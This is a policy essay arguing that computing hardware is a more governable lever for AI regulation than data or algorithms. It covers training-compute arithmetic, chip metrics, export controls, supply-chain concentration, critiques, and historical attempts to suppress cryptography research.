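# Compute as a Point of Control for AI Governance: Why Chips Offer Levers That Data and Algorithms Do Not

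## Computing power and the other inputs to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence. Almost every system now in public debate, including chatbots, comes from machine learning, in which developers write a procedure that uses examples to adjust a program, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The procedure takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. "Compute" is the usual name for both the computing power that performs this arithmetic and the hardware that supplies that power.

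Compute governance means influencing AI through the hardware it runs on. Governments can count that hardware, subsidise it, restrict its sale or attach legal duties to its use. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI, including data and algorithms, because chips are physical, countable, hard to hide in bulk and made by very few firms.

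### The AI triad

In 2020 Ben Buchanan summarised AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The sentence comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan wanted officials to do the same.

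Data are the examples a model learns from. For GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. Algorithms specify what to do with the examples, through the model's structure, the training method and the code for both. Compute carries out those instructions, which for GPT-3 took days on high-performance machines. These inputs partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm can reach the same result with less compute, which complicates any attempt to govern AI through compute alone.

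Sastry and colleagues add skilled people as a further input, since people must produce the other three and make them work together. Their example is the Transformer, the model structure behind most current language models. Its inventors had a new idea, but roughly the same data and compute as earlier researchers.

Training produces a model, which is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The training process consists of finding good values for them. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

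Buchanan observed in CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policy debates focused mostly on data and algorithms. He then worked in the Biden White House, and in late 2025 he said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that events had since confirmed the central role of computing power. He was assessing his own hypothesis, so the statistical evidence is a better test of it.

### Training and inference

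Training a language model begins with pre-training, in which a program predicts the next token in a stretch of text. Tokens are fragments of words, averaging about four characters in English for Llama 3. The program compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps a great many times. In a shorter second stage, called post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding.

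Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights no longer change. The program computes predictions and hands them to a user.

Generating one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular model serves millions of people all day, so its total inference compute can be large. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Those figures are old and cover whole companies running search, translation and voice recognition. The balance looks different for a frontier developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its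 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and that research and development took a larger share in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. The "training compute" developers normally report for a model, meaning the total number of operations used to produce it, therefore covers only a fraction of the compute the company used to develop it.

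### Chips and clusters

The central processor (CPU) of a laptop has a few powerful cores, suited to working quickly through varied instructions. Neural networks, the kind of program that machine learning now mostly trains, repeat the same multiplication and addition billions of times, on numbers that largely do not depend on one another. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because drawing an image also takes many small, independent calculations. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

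An AI chip is either a data-centre version of a graphics processor, such as Nvidia's H100, or a chip designed for AI from the start, such as Google's TPU. The H100's specifications show how specialised it is. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the chips in the university's own cluster, lists 67 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 990 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic on the circuits that Nvidia built for multiplying matrices. Neural networks can work with the less precise 16-bit numbers, so their developers get nearly fifteen times the speed from the same chip.

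One chip is not nearly enough to train a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the 810 gigabytes of Llama's weights would take eleven of them, and training needs considerably more memory. Developers therefore link chips into a cluster, which works as a single machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one used by Meta in unusual detail. Each server has eight GPUs and two CPUs, each rack holds two servers, and 192 racks make up a "pod" of 3,072 GPUs. Eight pods in one data-centre building form a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, of which Meta used up to about 16,000 for its largest model. The links between GPUs run at 400 gigabits a second.

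The team needed links that fast because it had split the model across chips, with different chips holding different layers or even parts of one layer. Intermediate results have to pass between them constantly, and the groups of chips synchronise after every training step. Without those links, 16,000 H100s would have the same theoretical arithmetic capacity but could not have trained this model in this way. A fault in one GPU can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days the team logged 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, and attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

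### Counting the operations in a training run

The unit of account is the operation, often written FLOP, for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP counts work done. FLOP per second, confusingly abbreviated FLOPS, measures how fast a chip does it.)

For language models there is a rule of thumb good enough for most purposes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it as follows. To compute a prediction, the program uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition for every token. With N weights, that makes 2N operations per token. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over a training set of D tokens:

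training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (N) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (D). 6 × N × D is therefore about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta reports.

The 6ND rule omits, among other things, the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, this omission is only roughly 4% for Llama at the passage length Meta mostly used. Using the wrong N can cause a much larger error. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which route each token through only a small part of the network, so N must be the number of weights active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that still treats 6ND as the standard approximation, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion weights in total and 13 billion active. On 17 trillion tokens, the active weights give 1.3 × 10^24 operations.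 Using the total instead would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would rank the model above Llama 3.1-405B, which actually took far more compute.

By the same reasoning, inference takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token, because it involves only the forward calculation. Once Llama 3.1-405B has processed about 47 trillion tokens for users, three times the number in its training set, inference has used as much compute as pre-training did.

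### Counting the hardware

The number of operations measures how much computing a job takes. Officials and analysts also need to measure stocks of chips, but a simple count is misleading because chips differ in speed. They commonly use two units instead.

The H100-equivalent expresses the computing power of any collection of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

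US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, gives this definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, so without the multiplication a manufacturer's choice of number format would change the score. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. An H100 performs about 990 trillion at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

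The way operations are counted can double a chip's stated speed. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 16 bits, twice the figure just used, because it includes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. The bureau and Epoch AI both exclude that gain from their definitions.

Both units are also based on peak speed and leave out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy for reasons like this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly addresses the problem by pairing a TPP limit of 21,000 with a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

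### How much hardware is 10^26 operations?

Regulators have used a training run of 10^26 operations as the threshold for models that concern them, beginning with a US executive order in October 2023. This is about two and a half times the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

No cluster runs at its peak speed, because chips spend part of their time idle or waiting on memory and the network. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that goes into useful arithmetic. Meta achieved 38 to 43%. At a more cautious 30%, an H100 delivers 0.3 × 990 trillion, or 297 trillion, useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 94 million chip-hours, which is 39 days on 100,000 chips.

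| H100s working together | Time at 30% utilisation | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,700 years | 8,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10.7 years | 8 years |
| 16,384 (Meta's largest configuration for Llama 3) | 238 days | 178 days |
| 100,000 | 39 days | 29 days |

The one-chip row is only a calculation, because a model of this size would not fit on one chip. A cluster of 1,000 chips could in principle finish training the model, but the model would be far out of date by then.

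The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who knows the number and type of chips a developer has, and how long it has had them, can calculate an upper limit on the size of any model it trained, without seeing the code or the data. This limit is loose because the observer has to guess at utilisation and cannot tell from the chip count whether the chips were training one model, training several or serving customers.

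100,000 H100s is no longer an unusually large number. It is under 1% of the world total above and about 6% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all of that capacity for a single run at 30% utilisation, 10^26 operations would have taken a little over two days.

Llama 3.1-405B illustrates how computing power differs from the other inputs to AI. Much of the model's training text came from the web. Meta described its methods in a public paper, and the engineers who devised them can take what they know to another employer. The weights are available to download. The 16,000 chips, however, stood in one building, each drawing up to 700 watts, and nobody else could use them while they were training Llama. An outside authority can therefore see, count and withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms.

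## The theoretical case for governing AI through its hardware

In 2018 most writing on AI policy ignored chips. According to Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), official reports mentioned computing power only to explain why machine learning had suddenly improved. A 2016 White House report listed more powerful computers as one of three causes, along with big data and better algorithms. Hwang thought hardware also helped determine who could build AI and who could regulate it. Hwang called hardware "one tangible point of control" for policymakers because chipmaking is more centralised than software or data, is easier for governments to monitor, and offers fewer ways around the rules.

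Hwang also expected compute to replace some data. A company with no records of how farm machinery behaves could, with enough chips, simulate the machinery and train a robot on the simulation. But the advantage of having more chips might not last. Researchers were already looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, and Hwang expected worries about access to chips to push researchers to find methods that need less computing power.

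Six years later, Sastry and colleagues turned this suggestion into a systematic argument. Their paper has nineteen authors, some then at OpenAI and others at universities and policy institutes, and includes a note that not all of them endorse every claim. It makes two main claims, which are easy to confuse.

1. Compute matters: the most capable AI models need a great deal of it.
2. Compute is governable: a society that wanted to monitor and restrict it could do so.

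An input can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Ideas such as the Transformer matter enormously, but inspectors cannot count them. A government could easily count the offices that AI companies rent, but the total would be a poor guide to what the companies can build. Either claim about compute could also become false while the other stayed true. If better algorithms sharply cut the need for compute, chips would be just as easy to count, but counting them would be less useful. If dozens of countries learned to make advanced chips, compute would matter as much as ever but be harder to control.

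As evidence for the first claim, Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers must also have spent far more money, presumably because it paid off. The claim applies to general-purpose frontier models, but not to every dangerous AI system. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

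As methods improve, the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls, while the compute needed to build the best model of the day keeps rising. Control over compute can therefore affect who reaches a capability first and how long others take to follow, but it can't keep that capability scarce permanently.

### Rivalry and excludability

The second claim starts from a distinction in economics. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. A sandwich, for example, is both rival and excludable, while a published theorem is neither.

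AI chips are both rivalrous and excludable. A chip performs a limited number of operations a second, so while it works on one developer's model it cannot work on another's. Whoever holds the chip can prevent others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A hacker might use someone else's chips for a while, but the owner can notice the extra load and cut off the hacker's access.

Datasets, code and weights are files, and one person's use of a file doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The owner can keep others from using a file for a time by keeping it secret. Once it gets out, anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Copyright, contracts and criminal law discourage copying but work badly across borders. Sastry and colleagues add that such rules may mostly hold back people who obey the law.

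A single theft of model weights can therefore do more damage than a single theft of chips, because the thief may give the model to the whole world without the owner ever noticing. Someone who steals a hundred chips gains only those chips, and the owner knows they are missing.

However, a government's ability to exclude developers from using chips depends on law and geography as well as on physics. Whoever holds a chip has physical control of it, and the holder is rarely the government. A regulator can therefore exclude a developer only through someone within its legal reach, such as a manufacturer, an exporter or a cloud company that rents out chips. Once a chip has gone abroad, its holder may be the developer the regulator wanted to exclude.

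### Four properties and what they rest on

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Only some of these four properties would survive almost any change in the chip industry.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find out that someone holds or uses an input. Chips are physically detectable because they turn electricity into heat. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But detectability also depends on chip design, which affects the power needed per operation, and on current training methods, which need fast links between chips and so lead developers to put them in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that methods needing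 less communication could reduce detectability. Finding a large data centre is also not enough to find an AI model, because most large data centres hold general-purpose machines.

Excludability, as above, is physical for the person holding the chip and legal for everybody else.

Quantifiability covers both the capacity of the hardware, which an inspector can count, and the compute used to train a particular model, which outsiders can only estimate or bound. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but "verified" is too strong for training compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

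Supply-chain concentration, meaning dependence on a few firms that nobody can quickly replace, is the least physical of the four properties. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds. This concentration is not physically necessary, but the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer could not catch up quickly. Sastry and colleagues accept that the situation could change, and they treat concentration partly as something that strengthens the other properties, since a regulator has fewer records to check when there is one main manufacturer.

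Ansari thinks time is short. Some of the technical checks that an AI treaty would need don't exist yet, and they could take most of a decade to develop and spread. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to require these checks for about that long.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

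| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements. It gives no scoring method, and some entries look debatable. Talent rates low on quantifiability because the usual measures of a scientist's output, such as citation counts, vary between fields and favour older people. A trained model rates high on concentration because few organisations can make one at the frontier, though this no longer helps a regulator once the weights are public.

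The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact scores. If compute were marked down from high to medium on every property, it would still do at least as well as data, algorithms and talent on each one, and would fall behind only the trained model, and only on concentration. It is much harder to show that compute is governable enough, because the table only compares the options, and the best of them might still be poor.

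### Hubs that let states watch and exclude

The political science paper *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) had already set out a general theory of how a government can use a concentrated industry against other countries. In 2018, for example, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. The sanctions had force because so many companies depend on a financial network centred on the United States.

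They describe the world economy as a set of networks, made up of participants and the connections between them. Some participants become hubs with far more connections than the rest. Newcomers prefer to join where others already are, services grow more useful as more people use them, and central firms learn faster because they see more business. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit. Governments then discover that they can use them in two ways:

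- The "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch. A government with authority over a hub can obtain the information passing through it.
- The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from the hub, or to punish them for using it.

To use a network hub for surveillance or exclusion, a government must have jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman tested this on two networks. Through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude others, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions that could order other countries cut off from the network.

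Chips look more like SWIFT than like the internet because Washington needs its allies to control them. Some of the crucial firms are American, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips imperfectly, since their case studies concern flows of information and a chip is a manufactured product. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from the theory, so the leverage would presumably disappear if advanced chips became such a commodity.

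Political scientists disagree about whether hubs last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several hubs and to become more even over time as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Even if they are right, a government that exploits a hub may speed its decline, because a country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own supply. Sastry and colleagues expect China to do this, and warn that a separate Chinese supply chain would reduce everyone's ability to govern AI through compute. Using a hub to exclude some customers can therefore weaken its use for surveillance, since the government can no longer watch customers who leave because they fear exclusion.

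Other governments can also retaliate through hubs they control. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman write that the United States is now experiencing this itself. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's chip controls with Western controls during the Cold War, raises the more basic question of whether the controls on China are as potent as their advocates claim.

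### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues name three capacities that a government with this leverage could have, which go beyond the watching and excluding that Farrell and Newman describe. Sastry and colleagues only sketch most of the mechanisms they propose for each capacity, and they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms are desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced AI. An international registry of AI chips could help provide it. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check the ledger for chips that were unaccounted for. Each chip might carry a unique identifier, though nobody has settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Because so few factories can make advanced chips, producing unregistered ones in secret would be hard. The registry would show who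 holds chips and how many, but not what they do with them.

Allocation means influencing who can build AI, and how fast. Governments already do this when they give university researchers time on public computers or block exports to a rival. A more radical idea is a compute reserve, which would work a little like a strategic oil reserve. A government, or a group of them, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and then sell or lease them at a rate of its choosing. The managers might review progress every six months and fill only half of each order if they judged that AI was moving too fast. The scheme depends on rivalry, because developers cannot use chips that the reserve is holding. A reserve of datasets would achieve nothing if copies were already in circulation. A compute reserve would be extremely expensive, since the chips would lose value in storage and the extra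 demand would probably raise prices. It would also give its managers a power over an entire technical field that societies rarely give to anyone.

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a regulator could enforce rules through the cloud companies. A developer might have to submit an audit of its model before a large deployment, and the cloud company would withhold computing power until it did. If the developer later broke the rules, the company could cut it off. Sastry and colleagues would have the regulator make these decisions and the cloud companies carry them out, because cloud companies have a financial incentive to approve customers. They also discuss chips that would automatically block prohibited computations, but call this highly speculative.

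### Regulating development or deployment

Most product regulation deals with sale and use. Governments ban the sale of unsafe goods and make manufacturers pay for the harm their products cause. Sastry and colleagues expect any system for governing AI to include similar rules on deployment, but they argue that these rules would come too late for the most severe risks.

Their first reason is that copies of a model are hard to find. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on up to 16,000 chips in one building, but the finished weights fit in the memory of eleven such chips. A regulator looking for the training run has to find a factory-sized site that uses a lot of power, while each copy needs only a few servers, which could be anywhere in the world. Developers may publish the weights, or a hacker or an employee may steal them. Criminals and hostile states won't register the copies they run, and they can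 also alter them. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an earlier Meta model, with one GPU and $200.

Second, a small deployment might do enormous harm. If a model designed a new pathogen for a single user, the design could spread long after the model was switched off. A model used only inside the company that made it might have access to private code and its own weights. Regulators who watched only widely used or obviously sensitive systems would miss both cases.

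If a single copy of a model could be catastrophic, the safest time to act is before the model exists. That means monitoring the inputs, and compute is the easiest input to monitor. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, gives a different reason to focus on compute. Researchers can't yet examine a frontier model's inner workings well enough to prove to another party what it will do, so the brief names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

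Most of the theoretical case for governing AI through its hardware depends on assumptions that may not hold. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or biased hiring software, regulators can act on the companies with the most customers and penalise them afterwards. The case for acting earlier requires models that are dangerous even in a single copy, and people disagree about how near those are. Regulators who act early also have poor information, because nobody can test what a model does before its training ends, and the compute it uses is only a rough guide. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, controlling training no longer helps with that model, and controlling compute restricts only people who want to run it on a large scale.

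### Is AI separable from computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise that AI is a distinct technology. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that the name covers many applications of what he calls the digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. Machine learning has been used on the internet for decades, and the worries people now have about chatbots are older than chatbots. A government that seriously tried to govern AI would therefore need to control semiconductors, cloud companies, data and software together. Mueller thinks this would damage free expression, competition and innovation, and that it probably wouldn't work because states compete and none has authority over the whole system.

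In a later paper, Mueller examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that, taken seriously, they amount to "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would rather regulate particular applications.

This is persuasive as an account of AI in general, since no regulator could clearly define a category covering every program that learns from data. But compute governance only has to identify the hardware for training frontier models. It also doesn't need control of all four parts of the ecosystem, because a developer who lacks any one essential input can't train the model.

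Sastry and colleagues argue that AI hardware forms a separate class. They estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of all kinds. Phones, laptops, cars and washing machines account for most of the rest, and rules on AI chips would not affect them. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not catch hobbyists either. They put the cost of renting that much compute at $100 million or more, which is a very cautious lower bound. At the price they quote, $5.60 an hour for an H100, the 94 million chip-hours needed at 30% utilisation would cost more than $500 million.

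The 1% share has very likely risen, since sales of AI chips have grown much faster than sales of phones, though there seems to be no comparable count for a later year. It would have to rise a long way to change the argument. If annual production of AI chips had grown tenfold while output of other high-end chips stayed flat, AI chips would still make up less than 10% of the total. Their designs also remain distinctive, with circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, and export officials can still write rules based on such differences.

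Two developments weaken the reply, however, the first of which is technical. Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming chips, with some loss of performance. If that became practical, regulators would have to either allow it or extend the rules to consumer hardware, which is what Mueller fears.

In 2022 it was fairly natural to think of AI chips as equipment for a handful of laboratories. Serving customers now takes a large share of a frontier developer's compute, so a rule about data-centre chips may affect the everyday work of millions of people who will never own one. Regulators can still distinguish these chips from other hardware, but it is much harder to separate the laboratories' own work from their customers' use.

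Mueller also seems right that controls tend to spread. The United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022. Analysts soon noticed that a foreign company could rent the same chips from a cloud provider, and proposed identity checks on cloud customers to close the gap. Each step was reasonable given the one before. These steps fall far short of total control of computing, but they move in the direction Mueller describes, and counting chips does not rule out further controls.

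### Privacy, concentrated power and the guardrails

People do much of their private and working life on computers, so a regulator that monitors computing may learn things it has no legitimate need to know. For compute governance, this risk arises mainly at cloud companies, whose customers want assurance that nobody is inspecting their data or copying their designs. Some monitoring can avoid this risk. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Network traffic can also help show what a cluster is being used for, since one serving the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one used for training mostly reads data stored nearby.

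Commercial secrets are harder to protect. An agency that collected every frontier developer's training plans would hold a detailed picture of the state of the art, and spies would want it. Staff who left the agency for a developer would take some knowledge of its competitors' plans with them. A leak could spread the capabilities that the agency was supposed to contain.

The objection about power may be the most serious, because it comes from the same facts as the case for compute governance. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that compute looks effective to govern because a few countries and companies have most of the access to advanced chips. To use that concentration, a regulator must gain authority over it. Companies may then try to capture the regulator, and officials may favour friends or punish opponents. An authoritarian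 government could use the same tools to decide who may compute at all. If regulators had remote shut-off systems, an attacker who took them over could disable important infrastructure.

A small number of companies already hold power over compute, and leaving it ungoverned would not disperse that power. *Digital Disintegration*, an essay on technological blocs, explains export controls and similar measures as attempts by states to confront those companies. But the coalitions of states it describes as the outcome offer little reassurance, because they control the key inputs together, shut others out and are often illiberal.

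Supporters of compute governance don't dismiss any of this. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, are all co-authors of the longer paper, and their article is more cautious than its title. They write that "some things are better ungoverned", and that being able to use compute as a tool doesn't mean governments always should. Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

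1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. Rules should apply to industrial quantities of data-centre chips, not to consumers.
2. Use methods that protect privacy. Regulators should ask for as little information as possible, and future technology might let a developer prove that it obeyed a rule while revealing nothing else.
3. Keep controls on compute for risks that justify acting in advance, such as harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
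4. Review the thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, since they can become too loose or too strict.
5. Write limits and procedures into law, including public consultation, judicial review, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

The first guardrail is the strongest reply to Mueller, and the third rules out using compute controls for most everyday problems with AI. The fifth depends on strong courts and a strong legislature, so it would restrain a government that already accepts limits but do little about the authoritarian one that critics worry about most. An annual review could also tighten controls as well as loosen them. If dangerous models became trainable on cheaper hardware, a regulator might use the review to lower the threshold, which would bring in the small users whom the first guardrail is meant to protect.

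Sastry and colleagues would rather keep the exemption, even though better chips and algorithms will make more capabilities, including some risky ones, possible on hardware that nobody monitors. They want governments to direct the most powerful machines towards defence, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, before the means of attack become widely available.

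## Historical evidence: attempts to control data, algorithms and trained models

Sastry and colleagues rate data, algorithms and trained models below compute on every property except the supply-chain concentration of trained models. These ratings are judgements, but governments, courts and companies have tried to control all three, and the results provide a rough check. The check is biased because secrets that leaked are much more likely to appear in the public record than secrets that were kept.

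### Algorithms: RSA and the National Security Agency

Until the mid-1970s the US government had a domestic near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key encryption. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA. An RSA user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Working out the second key from the first means splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, which nobody knew how to do quickly. The method needs no special equipment, so a competent programmer who has read the description can use it.

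In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a conference talk on the work. He warned that publishing research on encryption could break the laws on arms exports. His letter targeted the Stanford papers rather than RSA, but his reading of the law would have covered the whole field. Journalists soon discovered that Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The NSA's director later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own, as Wallerstein recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

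Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university could only defend him, not go to jail for him. Hellman gave the talk in October in place of two graduate students, who had more to lose from a long court case. By then, *Scientific American* had described RSA. The MIT group had also offered its technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), 7,000 people asked for it.

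The government's official efforts used several different powers:

- The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device from the University of Wisconsin and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers wanted to sell. The Wisconsin inventor faced up to two years in prison for disclosing his own idea. After public protests the government lifted both orders in 1978.
- Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, sought a law restricting cryptographic research, similar to the one on atomic energy. An internal NSA history described the bill as "dead on arrival".
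- The NSA reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation. It approved the one that paid for RSA, because Rivest had worded it so generally that the reviewers missed what it might lead to. In 1980 it objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest, and the foundation funded both.
- Researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 and found a security problem in two, which it resolved with the people involved. The system lasted about a decade and fell apart as uses for encryption multiplied.

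The government took no action against any of the inventors, although Schneier (1996) wrote in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that their work had arguably helped foreign cryptography more than anything released since.

Conditions for control were unusually good. Wallerstein described a field with only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency with the expertise to judge them. AI research is far larger. The Rivest grant also supports the low rating for detectability, since expert reviewers read the proposal and didn't recognise the threat.

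The NSA did better at influencing which encryption people used. It persuaded IBM to shorten the key in DES, the encryption standard for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 56, though it had asked for 48. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the change made it 256 times easier for an attacker to try them all. Inman also recalled that demand for strong encryption outside governments grew much more slowly than he had feared, which shows that an algorithm can be public for years before many people use it well.

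### Secrecy inside organisations

The NSA was trying to silence outsiders. An organisation can more easily keep a discovery secret if it made the discovery itself. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. But the MIT group found the same method independently only four years after GCHQ did.

AI companies have also tried to keep their methods secret. OpenAI explained in some detail how it had built GPT-3, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 it withheld the model's size, structure, data and training method. Sixteen months later Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which it judged comparable to GPT-4, with a long paper on how to build it. OpenAI's next big advance was o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024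 and hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a competitive model called R1 and an account of its training.

Secrecy has given these companies a head start, and they may have methods that nobody outside has guessed. In the cases outsiders can check, though, the head start lasted from a few months to a year or two.

Chip controls may also have pushed developers towards more efficient algorithms, as Hwang expected. Yutong Zhang, the president of the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, said the company knew it could not simply add compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot says that training its Kimi K3 model was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. It has since published two of the design changes behind the model, which American developers are free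 to copy.

The low rating for the excludability of algorithms looks right.

### Proposals to govern data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes a detailed case for using data as a lever, but concedes that anyone can easily copy data and carry it away on a hard drive.

Their reason for trying anyway is that data shape what a model learns. Chip controls limit the amount of training a developer can do on any subject, useful or harmful. Removing instructions for making a pathogen from the training set would target the dangerous ability itself. They propose five main measures:

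1. People who publish hazardous documents would insert a "canary token", a random string registered with a regulator. Developers would have to scan for these strings and exclude any content containing one.
2. Developers would have to filter harmful material out of their datasets, using criteria from a government safety agency.
3. Developers above a certain size, and companies that sell data, would disclose their datasets to an auditor.
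4. Both would have to protect datasets as carefully as developers protect weights.
5. Data vendors would verify their customers' identities and report who had requested certain datasets, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

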